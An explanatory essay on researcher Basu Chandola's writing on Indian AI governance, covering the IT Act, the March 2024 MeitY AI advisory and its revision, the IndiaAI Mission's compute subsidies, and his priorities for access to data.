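# Basu Chandola on How India Should Govern AI

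## Who Basu Chandola is and what he has written on AI policy

Basu Chandola is an Indian technology policy researcher and an Associate Fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. His main text on AI regulation is a chapter in *India's AI Imperative* (2025), which he edited for ORF with Anulekha Nandi and Anirban Sarma. He wrote the chapter with two ORF colleagues, Nandi and Debajyoti Chakravarty. The three argue that India should settle on an approach to AI regulation and give the field a stable, predictable policy that balances innovation against safety. They also want a central body with the power to enforce the rules and adjudicate, but they write much less about what the rules should contain.

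The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) page *Basu Chandola* lists his fields as AI, data governance, competition law, cybersecurity and digital public infrastructure (shared digital systems, such as those for identity or payments, on which other services run). While India held the presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, in 2023, he was a consultant to the G20 Secretariat in India's Ministry of External Affairs and worked on the G20 High-Level Principles on Harnessing Data for Development. ORF later seconded him to the secretariat of the India AI Impact Summit, the international meeting that India hosted in February 2026, where he did research, drafting and negotiation for the working group on human capital. That secretariat came under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, so Chandola has worked for the ministry whose policy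 he analyses.

His secondment came after the two chapters he wrote for the ORF volume, which was published in January 2025, a month before India took on the summit. His G20 work came before them, and Nandi and colleagues describe India's "pro-innovation" approach to governance at the G20 without criticism. Their account of what the government wants also relies largely on official press releases and news reports of remarks by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, so it is a fair guide to official aims but hardly an independent test of them.

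The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) was founded in 1990. The MacArthur Foundation, one of its donors, describes it as independent and nonpartisan on its grants page *Observer Research Foundation*. According to ORF's own list of domestic donations, the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries gave ₹22.5 crore (225 million rupees) in core funding in the year to March 2025, while the Ministry of External Affairs and companies including Facebook's Indian arm paid for projects. ORF's list of foreign donors for the same year includes the Gates Foundation, Google and Microsoft. The regulator that Chandola and his co-authors propose would probably cover such technology companies, so it is hard to read the proposal as a simple favour to donors.

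### His texts on AI

Chandola's signed work on AI governance includes three pieces in the 2025 volume. He also wrote an earlier essay on data protection and based part of his data chapter on it.

| Date | Text | Co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Assessing India's Position on Data Protection", in ORF's *Digital Debates* | None | Data protection policy |
| January 2025 | Editors' Note to *India's AI Imperative* | Nandi, Sarma | India's strengths and gaps in AI |
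| January 2025 | "Strengthening Institutions and Governance" | Nandi, Chakravarty | Past policy, regulation, the case for a central body |
| January 2025 | "Data as Fuel for AI Aspirations" | None | Access to data for Indian developers |

The Editors' Note treats regulation as one part of national capacity, alongside computing power, data and skills. The editors cite rankings that disagree widely about India. An International Monetary Fund index puts it 72nd of 174 countries, while Boston Consulting Group places it in the top ten of 73. The editors write that most such indexes agree on the strength of India's technical workforce and suggest that infrastructure and regulation need work. Chandola and his fellow editors thus start from the view that poor regulation is partly a competitive handicap, though they are also concerned with protecting people from harm.

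The data chapter is the only one of the three AI pieces that Chandola wrote alone, and it deals mostly with the supply of datasets. His views on regulation have to come from the governance chapter, which he wrote with Nandi, and readers can't tell which parts are his. Nandi probably contributed more on at least one point, the idea of a "responsive and risk-based" framework. Saran, Nandi and Patil (2024) had already argued for one in *Moving Horizons*, an ORF report, and the governance chapter uses the same phrase and cites the report.

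*AI Governance in India*, which ORF published in December 2023, is easy to mistake for Chandola's work. In it, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote up a round table that ORF had held the month before with 25 people from business, think tanks and academia. Chandola is not among the four authors or the listed participants. Sharma and colleagues made proposals that are not in his 2025 chapters. They recommended an agency to license AI technology and service providers, and wanted all developers to use licensed providers. They also thought India might not need new laws, since existing ones could deal with deepfakes and data breaches if the government closed the gaps.

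### The law that already applies

India had no statute on AI when Nandi and colleagues wrote in January 2025, and it still had none in December 2026. It instead extends older laws to cover AI. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, gives the example of deepfakes, impersonation and automated fraud, which may bring liability under consumer protection law, the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) and general criminal law. Krishnamurthy, in *India's AI Governance Regime*, names three main sources of oversight as of February 2026: the IT Act, the rules for online platforms under it, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023.

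Parliament wrote the IT Act for an early internet, and the Act's original purpose was to give legal force to electronic records, transactions and signatures. The government called the regulatory landscape "old and dated" in its slides *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), which outlined a replacement for the Act.

The part of the IT Act that matters most for AI concerns intermediaries, which are services that store or pass on other people's content, such as social networks. Section 79 gives them a safe harbour, meaning they are not liable for what their users post if they meet certain duties. According to Anand and Rampal (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a platform loses this protection if it breaks the 2021 rules that set out those duties, or defies an order from a court or the government. It then becomes liable together with whoever made the content.

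This gives the government strong leverage over platforms. It can add to their duties by amending the rules, without a new act of Parliament, and a platform that ignores those duties risks liability for its users' posts. But safe harbour fits generative AI awkwardly because it is designed for content that someone else produced. A chatbot composes its own answers, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the company behind it is an intermediary.

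In February 2026, the government amended the 2021 rules to define synthetic content, as The Pioneer reported in *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The definition broadly covers audio and images that AI has made or altered and that look or sound real. It excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Once a court or competent authority flags such content, a platform has three hours to take it down. In practice, these are binding rules on AI, although they bind the platforms that carry the content and do little to govern how developers build or test a model.

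Data protection took much longer, and Chandola's data chapter sets out the chronology, starting in January 2012 with an expert committee on privacy under Justice A.P. Shah. In August 2017 the Supreme Court affirmed privacy as a fundamental right. A second committee, under Justice B.N. Srikrishna, produced a draft bill in July 2018. The government introduced a version in Parliament in December 2019, withdrew it in August 2022 and published a new draft that November. Parliament passed the act in August 2023, as Carnegie India's *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law* records.

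AI was already part of that debate. In a white paper, Srikrishna's committee called for balancing innovation and privacy, partly so that AI could grow. In its final report, it also recommended that a copy of personal data stay in India, with critical data held only there, so that the country could capture the economic benefits. The 2023 act is relevant to AI when a developer trains a model on information about identifiable people. It offers much less protection to someone rejected by a biased hiring system if the company obtained its data lawfully.

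Sector regulators have filled some of the remaining gaps. According to Nandi and colleagues' timeline, the securities regulator told mutual funds to report their AI and machine-learning systems as early as May 2019. The telecoms regulator issued recommendations on AI in July 2023, and the competition authority invited proposals for a market study in April 2024. This activity supports the authors' point that many bodies are working on AI, and it weakens any suggestion that AI is unregulated because India has no AI statute.

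Officials defended this patchwork until recently. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said that existing law had been adequate for the first concerns but that it was probably time to look at separate legislation, according to The Pioneer. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis for a "techno-legal" framework, the Hindustan Times reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The paper did not appear in that time, and on 6 December the newspaper reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) that the ministry attributed the delay to recent advances in AI.

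### What the earlier reports asked of the state

The government had been collecting advice on AI since 2018, and Nandi and colleagues review the main documents. The earliest came in March 2018 from a task force that the Ministry of Commerce and Industry had set up. Its members saw the state mainly as a helper of industry and asked for data policies, tax incentives and technical standards from the Bureau of Indian Standards. Chandola adds in his own chapter that they also asked for data banks and exchanges through which organisations could share data, policies on who owns it and who may use it, and an ombudsman.

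Three months later NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. It gave the state three roles, as facilitator, promoter and owner. It recommended that the government share its own data, digitise and crowdsource more, and allow for data sharing by companies and consenting individuals. It also stressed the need for frameworks on ethics, privacy, security and intellectual property. The government would therefore both promote the industry and set limits on it, a tension the chapter does not discuss.

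MeitY had meanwhile formed four committees of its own in February 2018, and it released their draft reports in July 2019. Committee D, which dealt with cybersecurity, safety, law and ethics, called for comprehensive guidelines on fairness, transparency and accountability, and for flexible principles to guide companies in regulating themselves. This light-touch approach relies on guidance, voluntary commitments and existing law instead of new duties specific to AI. Its weakness, familiar from other industries, is that a company that ignores a guideline may suffer only some damage to its reputation.

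In two 2021 papers on responsible AI, NITI Aayog also asked the government to spread awareness, build capacity, and strengthen its regulatory and policy interventions so that people could trust AI systems. It proposed seven principles for managing those systems: safety and reliability, equality, inclusion and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and upholding positive human values.

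These principles are so broad that few people would object to any of them, but their breadth also makes them hard to apply. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI cannot tell from the word "equality" what test its model must pass, and the principles alone give no official the power to decide. Nandi and colleagues reproduce the list without discussing how a regulator might apply it.

They criticise the documents as a group. Some put the growth of the AI industry first, others national security or economic transformation, and any new institutions the documents propose cover only parts of the field, such as data. The authors conclude that India must harmonise its policies, and they cite this need as one reason for a central body. They also repeat Mohanty and Sahu's judgement, in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), that India has alternated between a "hands-off" stance and intervention.

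The reports from 2018 to 2021 fit the complaint about scattered priorities better than the idea that India changed its position. Over those three years the advice moved fairly steadily from tax incentives and data banks towards principles and some regulation, and by the authors' own account it never included a call for a dedicated AI law. The sharper changes came once MeitY began to act on its own authority, when it outlined the Digital India Act in March 2023 and issued an advisory to AI platforms a year later.

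## The Digital India Act and the March 2024 AI advisory

The governance chapter has one sentence on the alternation between hands-off and interventionist policy, and its only evidence is a citation of Mohanty and Sahu. Their paper for Carnegie India draws on public documents and seventeen anonymous interviews with senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars.

Mohanty and Sahu date the alternation from 2022, though their main examples come from 2023 and 2024. In March 2023, MeitY's outline of the Digital India Act referred to regulating high-risk AI systems. In April the government told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". Little happened for almost a year. On 1 March 2024, MeitY told companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models, but it withdrew the demand two weeks later.

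These dates only loosely fit the idea of a swing, because the outline and the statement to Parliament came within weeks of each other. The government seems to have held two positions at once in the spring of 2023. Mohanty and Sahu attribute this to disagreement among officials. MeitY preferred a light touch, but a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention", and another official told them that MeitY was "not doing enough" about AI's risks. An official also told them that the March 2024 advisory resulted from another agency's influence. That claim rests on one anonymous remark, and it would shift responsibility away from MeitY, which issued the advisory.

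The chapter repeats the description but leaves out the explanation, which matters for choosing a remedy. If India's policy wavers because its agencies disagree, a clearer written policy won't help unless someone can make the agencies follow it.

### The Digital India Act

MeitY announced in 2022 that it meant to replace the IT Act, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Nandi and colleagues list what the ministry's March 2023 slides covered on AI:

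- a definition of high-risk AI, and rules for it
- a legal testing framework to examine models of regulation
- safe harbour for AI intermediaries
- algorithmic accountability, broadly the duty to answer for what an automated system decides
- assessments of vulnerabilities and "zero-day" threats, which exploit flaws that a system's maker has had no time to fix
- the ethical use of AI tools, to protect users' rights and choices

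These are closer to topics for a law than provisions of one. The definition of "high-risk" would matter most, since it would determine whether any duties applied to a hiring system or a loan-scoring model, but the chapter gives no criteria for it. Under the safe harbour item, Parliament could have protected AI companies from liability for what their systems produce, or specified when they lose that protection. The Internet Governance Project thought the slides treated AI's harms mainly as a problem of misinformation, which would make the plan narrower than the list suggests.

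The bill then stalled. In March 2024 the ministry had still not published a draft. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), expected one to go out for consultation that July. On 1 July the news site Moneycontrol reported that the bill would probably be late and that the government might opt for smaller, urgent regulations instead. Nandi and colleagues cite that report when they write that progress "has been limited". This understates the delay, since the government had not introduced the bill almost two years after outlining it.

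MeitY was considering a smaller step, an amendment to the IT Act, which Mohanty and Sahu expected to take less time than a new statute. There was also little demand for a comprehensive AI law. None of the industry representatives they spoke to wanted a standalone law, and most of the activists and academics agreed that India should not have one yet, although some of them distrusted the industry's case for regulating itself.

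By late 2026 the Digital India Act had not replaced the IT Act. In June, Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said that the existing law dated from well before AI's rapid rise and that India might need a new framework. The ministry had argued much the same in 2023. But The Pioneer's report on plans for a separate AI law did not mention the Digital India Act. If the outline's AI provisions return, they will probably be in a different bill.

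At least one question in the outline was still open. A lawyer had told Mohanty and Sahu in 2024 that the IT Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary depends on the service's nature and functions, the news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). So a company that runs a chatbot must still work out for itself whether it has safe harbour.

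### What the 1 March text asked for

With no new act expected soon, MeitY used advisories, notices that tell companies what it expects of them. In November 2023 it asked large social networks to take down deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint, and on 26 December it reminded all intermediaries of their duties under the 2021 rules. On 1 March 2024 it issued another advisory, the two-page *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024).

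In the advisory's first clause, the government told intermediaries and platforms to make sure that AI on their services did not let users post or share unlawful content, as defined in the 2021 rules, or otherwise break the IT Act. This content includes impersonation, misinformation, copyright infringement and threats to national security. The clause added little to the law, since platforms already had duties about such content, whatever tool produced it.

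The second clause went further, telling platforms not to permit "any bias or discrimination" or any threat to the integrity of elections, including through AI. India was weeks away from a general election. The rules already covered election misinformation but not bias, and AZB & Partners noted that MeitY never defined bias. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, doubted that anyone could fully comply, because bias can enter a system at any stage from design to deployment and some of it appears only in use. She added that most Indian languages give nouns a gender, so developers would have to look for bias differently than they do in English.

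The third clause caused the uproar. It required companies to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet". "Unreliable" could describe every chatbot, since they all make mistakes. Companies also had to label the models' output as possibly wrong, and could use a pop-up to tell users. The notice did not specify how to apply, what evidence to send or how long a decision would take. India also had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory for AI, as Tripathy pointed out, so a company had no way to show that its model was tested enough to escape the clause.

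Under a fourth clause, which largely restated the 2021 rules, platforms were to warn users that unlawful posts could lead to removal, suspension or punishment. If a service let people create or alter text, audio or video that might be used as misinformation or a deepfake, it was to attach a label or permanent metadata (information embedded in the file) that could identify the service used, or the user and the "first originator". Companies were to comply at once and, within 15 days, report to the ministry on what they had done.

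### Gemini, the protests and the revision

Shortly before the advisory, someone had asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, called its answer a direct violation of the intermediary rules and of criminal law, as Sinha (2024) recounts in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. A news agency report on LatestLY also linked the advisory to this controversy. The timing makes a connection likely, particularly for the clause on bias, but the controversy can't fully explain the advisory because the ministry had already been issuing notices on deepfakes for months. The Internet Governance Project observed that Krutrim, an Indian chatbot that had also given users invented facts, attracted much less attention.

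Founders objected within days. Some told the government that its notice "kills startups trying to build something in the field", arguing that only large companies could afford the testing and the wait for approval. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to the media law site IPRMENTLAW. Others spoke of a new "license raj", after the industrial permit system India largely dismantled in 1991. Lawyers asked what power the ministry was using, since the notice cited no provision that let it demand prior approval.

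On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to startups. The IT Act and its rules do not define a "platform", but they define a significant social media intermediary as a social network with at least five million registered users in India. Vaishnaw said the same day that the ministry had these in mind. In a second post Chandrasekhar presented permission as a kind of insurance that would protect companies releasing under-tested AI from liability if it caused harm. Sinha reasonably replied that no law he could identify allowed the ministry to grant such protection, and that if it was worth having, it made little sense to deny it to startups.

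MeitY replaced the notice on 15 March. The table is based on the accounts by AZB & Partners and by another law firm, JSA, in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

| Part of the 1 March notice | What MeitY did with it on 15 March |
|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Dropped it |
| Report to the ministry within 15 days | Dropped it |
| Warning that output may be unreliable | Kept it, and allowed equivalents to a pop-up |
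| Bias, discrimination and elections | Kept it |
| Unlawful content | Widened it to cover content that breaks any Indian law |
| Labels or metadata on synthetic media | Kept it, and extended it to users who alter the content |
| Immediate compliance | Kept it |

The law firm JSA thought the new metadata clause covered the first creator of the content as well as anyone who later changed it, while another firm, AZB & Partners, described only the service used and the user who made the change. The difference matters in practice because tracing a message's origin had already caused technical trouble for WhatsApp.

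MeitY did not include the exemption for startups in the new version of the advisory. The text applied to every intermediary and platform, but Business Today (2024) reported that MeitY sent it to only eight: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. A small company could reasonably have concluded that the advisory would not be enforced against it, but its only evidence would have been ministers' remarks and the list of recipients.

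### Whether the advisory "mandates" anything

In one short paragraph on the advisory, Nandi and colleagues write that MeitY issued it in March 2024 and then revised it, and that it "mandates" that AI intermediaries keep AI from enabling breaches of the IT Act. Intermediaries "must" also prevent bias, take steps to keep elections unbiased and tell users that AI can be wrong. This is a fair summary of much of the 15 March version, but it omits that MeitY had first demanded permission, that founders and lawyers had protested, and why the ministry changed its mind. The omission weakens their argument, because the permission clause is probably the best Indian example of the unpredictability they want to end.

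Their verb is also open to challenge. AZB & Partners concluded that the revised advisory was not binding, because its terms were recommendations and MeitY had not issued it under an applicable provision of the IT Act. Vaishnaw had already said publicly that the first version was not binding. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that advisories are not binding rules in Indian law, and MeitY officials described the revised text as guidance. In the 1 March notice, companies are "advised" and "requested" to comply, but under-tested models "must" have permission. The notice threatens prosecution for breaking the IT Act or its rules, but not for ignoring the notice itself.

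Tripathy took a middle view, agreeing that the revised advisory might not be binding in itself. But she argued that much of it explains duties platforms already have under the 2021 rules, so a company that ignored it could end up breaking those rules and losing its safe harbour. This seems right, and it means that whether platforms must comply depends on the clause. "Mandates" is accurate for unlawful content, because the IT Act and its rules already impose that duty. It is too strong for bias and for warnings about unreliable output, where the advisory went beyond the rules. The chapter uses the same language for all of them, though Mohanty and Sahu, its source for the shifts in policy, also wrote that the first notice "mandated compliance".

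The ministry's later actions support the narrower reading. In March 2026 it published a draft amendment to the 2021 rules that would make safe harbour depend on obeying its written advisories, directions and guidelines. It would hardly have needed the amendment if its advisories had already been binding. According to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour*, no rule had previously made safe harbour depend on following advisories, and platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva wrote that companies had complied to manage their risks, not because a provision required it.

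The draft also requires each direction to state its legal basis and scope and to be consistent with the IT Act, which would address some of the complaints of 2024. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups and academics, still opposed it. Its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* argues that platforms would treat an official's preference like a lawful order and remove too much content. In August an official said the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package, as Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The advisories continued, and one in December 2026 called on platforms to show users the government takedown notices that affected them, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

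### Predictability or agility

The chapter calls for a "stable, predictable policy environment". Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, viewed the events of March 2024 more favourably. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, he wrote that May that the quick withdrawal showed the government's "nimbleness and agility". He thought the government wanted to leave companies free to develop AI while setting broad limits and stepping in as problems arose. He expected the revision to encourage OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to bring more of their models to India, and thought regulatory confusion had not deterred investors.

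Nachiappan's main example of this is the chipmaker Nvidia's partnerships with the Indian groups Reliance and Tata. Nvidia announced them in September 2023, about six months before the advisory, so they can't show how investors reacted to it. He also concedes that the government's clarifications "muddied the waters further".

He is right that withdrawing a bad rule in two weeks is better than defending it for two years. But the objections that led MeitY to drop the permission clause were obvious, and a short consultation would probably have raised them before MeitY published anything. Skipping consultation also hurts small companies more than large ones. Google can pay lawyers to interpret a minister's posts, while a startup with a model ready to launch on 5 March 2024 had to guess. The proposed rule on advisories would make mistakes like this more harmful, since a company that waited for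 the ministry to reconsider could lose its safe harbour in the meantime. The chapter has the better argument on this point, though it does not use the episode to support it.

MeitY's policy was more consistent than its announcements. MeitY kept the request to label synthetic media when it revised the advisory on 15 March, and the 2026 amendments to the rules made labelling a binding duty. Platforms must now ensure that lawful AI-generated content carries clear labels and traceable metadata, or lose their safe harbour, ANI reported. The government has since proposed that labels on video stay visible throughout. A company that had built labelling tools in 2024, before they were required, would have been well prepared. The chapter's paragraph on the advisory also omits the labelling of synthetic media.

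## The IndiaAI Mission and access to data

The government made its largest commitment to the AI industry on 7 March 2024, between the two versions of the AI advisory, when the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. The five-year programme, costing ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees), is meant to supply developers with computing power, data, skills and finance. The government's press office, PIB, announced it the same day in *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), and a minister confirmed the date that December in a reply to the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024). In the ORF volume, Chandola's data chapter correctly dates the Mission to 2024, but Nandi's chapter on computing dates it to 2023 and another passage to July 2024.

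PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* describes the Mission's seven components. The amounts below come from a parliamentary reply that Sachdeva, in *Accessing AI Data*, reproduces for the think tank IMPRI. Overheads account for the remaining 1 percent.

| Component | What it pays for | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | At least 10,000 AI chips and a marketplace for AI services | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
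| Foundation models | Large general models and specialised ones, built in India | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | Capital for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | University courses, and labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | AI for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | A single site for non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
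| Safe and trusted AI | Tools, self-assessment checklists and guidelines | 20.46 | 0.2% |

Actual spending has been far lower. According to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government spent ₹19 crore in the first financial year, cut its estimate for the second from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the third. Together, the three years come to about 18 percent of the five-year outlay.

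### How a developer gets computing power

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run most AI models. Private companies bid to supply GPU time at a low fixed rate, and the government pays part of the user's bill rather than buying most of the chips itself.

A startup or researcher applies through the IndiaAI compute portal. The applicant logs in with a government digital identity, uploads proof of eligibility, and submits a project proposal with an estimate of the computing it needs. The portal automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU hours. A committee decides on larger requests, taking applications until the 25th of each month and publishing its decisions around the 10th of the next. Successful applicants have 30 days to start, and they pay the supplier whatever the subsidy does not cover. Under the IndiaAI eligibility rules, a researcher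 can qualify with 150 citations or an h-index of 5 (five papers with at least five citations each). Either threshold is easy for a professor to meet but hard for someone just starting out, although students have a separate route.

Nandi's chapter gives a target of 10,000 GPUs and a subsidy of up to 50 percent. India passed the target quickly, and by March 2026 the Mission had 38,231 GPUs, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). In October the government was planning to add another 10,000. According to a ministerial reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the average price was ₹115 per GPU hour and the state contributed up to 40 percent, rather than the 50 percent in Nandi's chapter. However, companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, can have the full cost covered, as Outlook Business'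 *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported.

Demand has not kept up with supply. In February 2026, Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users on the portal and 15,114 GPUs in use, about two-fifths of the total, and suggested that bureaucratic hurdles might be to blame. By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Those hours would occupy all the GPUs for only ten days, but the figure probably leaves out most of the computing for foundation models. At ₹115 an hour, the approved hours would cost roughly ₹107 crore, while IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* listed about ₹1,326 crore in subsidies.

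In October a senior official conceded that Indian uptake was too low. The ministry therefore planned to let suppliers sell GPU time abroad, and to buy five years of GPU time from the winners of the next round, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The second measure moves the risk of idle chips from the suppliers to the state. Nandi had anticipated part of the problem when she wrote that most Indian demand came from companies building applications on existing models, which takes much less computing than training a new model.

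### The argument of the data chapter

Chandola's chapter is about data, the other main input. He begins with a diagram from NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy, in which developers capture data, clean it, label and annotate it, train a model on it, and then test the model on new data. He also cites a government expert committee, which found that an accurate prediction model needs separate datasets for training, fine-tuning and testing. A team with plenty of text to train on may therefore still lack reliable test data.

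Chandola then argues that Indian policy mainly opens data the government already owns. A 2012 policy covers data collected with public money and sorts what can be shared into open, registered and restricted access. Two portals publish much of it. Chandola counts 475,713 resources, 7,621 catalogues and 247,984 APIs (interfaces through which software can fetch data) on the Open Government Data Portal. The newer National Data and Analytics Platform, which NITI Aayog runs, had over 4,700 datasets from 53 ministries and 31 sectors in December 2024. Its coverage had hardly changed by 2026, when Reporter Post's *India advances AI-led transformation of public data ecosystem* listed 52 ministries and the same 31 sectors.

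These totals are hard to interpret because neither shows how much of the material would help anyone train a model. A table of crop yields by district is useful for building a farming app, but it does little to help a chatbot understand spoken Marathi.

Chandola says Big Tech often controls proprietary data and dominates the supply through deals with content owners and through data brokers, firms that collect and sell data. He gives no figures for how much data Big Tech holds or what Indian developers pay for it. He concludes that Indian startups, researchers and companies need alternative sources.

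In a section on data centres, Chandola also reports that India leads the Asia-Pacific region with about 950 megawatts of capacity. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a data centre in Mumbai can store an American company's data as easily as an Indian one's, and its location gives a startup no right to use the data stored there.

### What became of his five priorities

Chandola's first request was for the Mission's datasets platform to open as soon as possible. He expected it in January 2025, and the government launched it as AIKosh on 6 March that year. It opened with 316 datasets, according to WebJosh's *Government launches data platform for Indian AI models* (2025). By 2 August 2026, Sachdeva reports, it had 13,970 datasets, 329 models, 26,951 registered users and 55,706 downloads. The platform has grown fast, but downloads average about two per user. Contributors can list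 a dataset but require permission to download it. Sachdeva is enthusiastic about the platform, but points out that the ministry set no targets for it, that no data show whether the material has been useful, and that such quick growth raises doubts about quality.

He also wanted good datasets in Indian languages as well as English, and this is probably where India has done best. Most of the datasets at launch were for building or checking translation tools for Indian languages. Bhashini, the government's translation programme, hosts more than 350 models for tasks such as speech recognition and translation, according to PIB. Sachdeva writes that the Indian developers Sarvam AI and BharatGen have used AIKosh data to train language models. The totals don't show how evenly the data cover India's 22 officially scheduled languages, let alone the hundreds of others.

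The third priority has made the least progress. In February 2022 MeitY published a draft policy on access to non-personal data, then withdrew it after criticism. In May it released another, the Draft National Data Governance Framework Policy, which was supposed to create a large repository of Indian datasets. The finance minister promised the policy in her 2023 budget speech, but it was still a draft when Chandola wrote. There is no sign that the government had adopted it by late 2026.

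He wanted a National Data Management Office to accompany the policy and set common standards across government. At the Cabinet briefing in March 2024, a minister promised a National Data Management Officer, according to India Seatrade News' *Cabinet approves India AI Mission at an outlay of Rs 10,372 crore*. In September 2026 Saurabh Garg, the senior civil servant at the statistics ministry, was still calling for data to flow freely between ministries and states, according to Business Standard's *Mospi secy calls for breaking data silos* (2026). That same week he also described a five-step process for harmonising government data, in Business Standard's *Govt taking steps to build harmonised data infrastructure* (2026). Officials are doing some of the office's intended work without the policy.

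On trust, Chandola asks for policies that address privacy and security but does not specify any, so almost any measure could count as progress. India already had its 2023 data protection act. MeitY took the most relevant new step on 31 October 2026, when it launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training. The framework combines contractual permissions, controlled computing environments and privacy safeguards so that institutions can share data for training while keeping control of it, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). In principle, a hospital could let a developer train a model on its scans without giving the scans away, but the handbook is too new to know how many hospitals will agree.

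His final priority is that government data should represent all sections of society, since a model works less well for people whom its data leave out. This is the hardest to assess because the published figures for AIKosh break down its contents by sector, not by social group. In February 2026, the government took a step in this direction by launching BODH, a platform for evaluating health AI on diverse, anonymised patient data. Chandola proposes improving internet access and narrowing the digital divide. That would help with data from online services, but household surveys can miss people for other reasons, such as a poor sample or a form in the wrong language.

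### Whether public data can close the gap

Chandola identifies a shortage of proprietary data, yet four of his five priorities concern a government platform or the government's own records. More public data would help in areas where the state is the main collector, such as agriculture, public health and transport. But it is a poor substitute for the data large technology companies have, including search histories, licensed news archives and years of users' conversations. Those companies can also use open data, so publishing it may help Google as much as a startup in Bengaluru.

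The public sector can do more when it pays for new data, such as speech recordings in languages that companies have neglected. This is the strongest case for Chandola's approach, and the area where the Mission's budget looks most lopsided. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that competition will make computing cheaper whether or not India subsidises it, while nobody else will collect India's data for it. The unused GPUs support this argument to some extent. A small share of the budget does not prove neglect, since publishing an existing dataset costs much less than running thousands of chips. But collecting and annotating speech in dozens of languages is expensive, and ₹199.55 crore over five years will not pay for much of it. However, Sahdev gives too little weight to Nandi's warning that shortages or American export controls could limit access to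 chips at any price.

Private holders could supply some of the missing data. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that it designed AIKosh to accept contributors from outside government, and DEPA is an attempt to reassure institutions that fear losing control of their data. In July 2026 Vaishnaw said the government might also pilot data trusts at the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad. The trusts would hold sector-specific datasets and let startups, researchers and companies use them under set conditions, according to Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026).

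All these schemes appear to be voluntary. A hospital or university might join because it gains from better models and does not compete with their developers. A technology company has little reason to join if its data gives it an advantage. Chandola reports that NITI Aayog recommended data sharing by companies in 2018, but nothing on his own list would require companies to share data, pay them to do so or use competition law to bring it about. The omission of competition law is surprising because it is one of his fields.

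### Growth, chosen companies and protection

Some critics doubt that the Mission is building an industry. Takshashila estimates that by February 2026, over 85 percent of the computing subsidy had gone to Indian generative AI models, whose developers keep the intellectual property. In November one of these developers, Sarvam, announced a service for running openly available models, some of them Chinese. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a company with preferential access to GPUs should be accountable for what it was supposed to build, but they mainly blame government policy for backing selected companies without developing the wider industry. Chandola's proposals fit this criticism fairly well, because a shared dataset can help hundreds of small developers rather than the single company that receives a large grant of GPU time.

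Another criticism is that India's AI policy favours market growth over protection. The Mission allots over 200 times as much to computing as to safe and trusted AI. Spending is an imperfect measure of protection, since a strict law can cost the government very little. But the safety component pays for tools, and for checklists and guidelines that companies can ignore.

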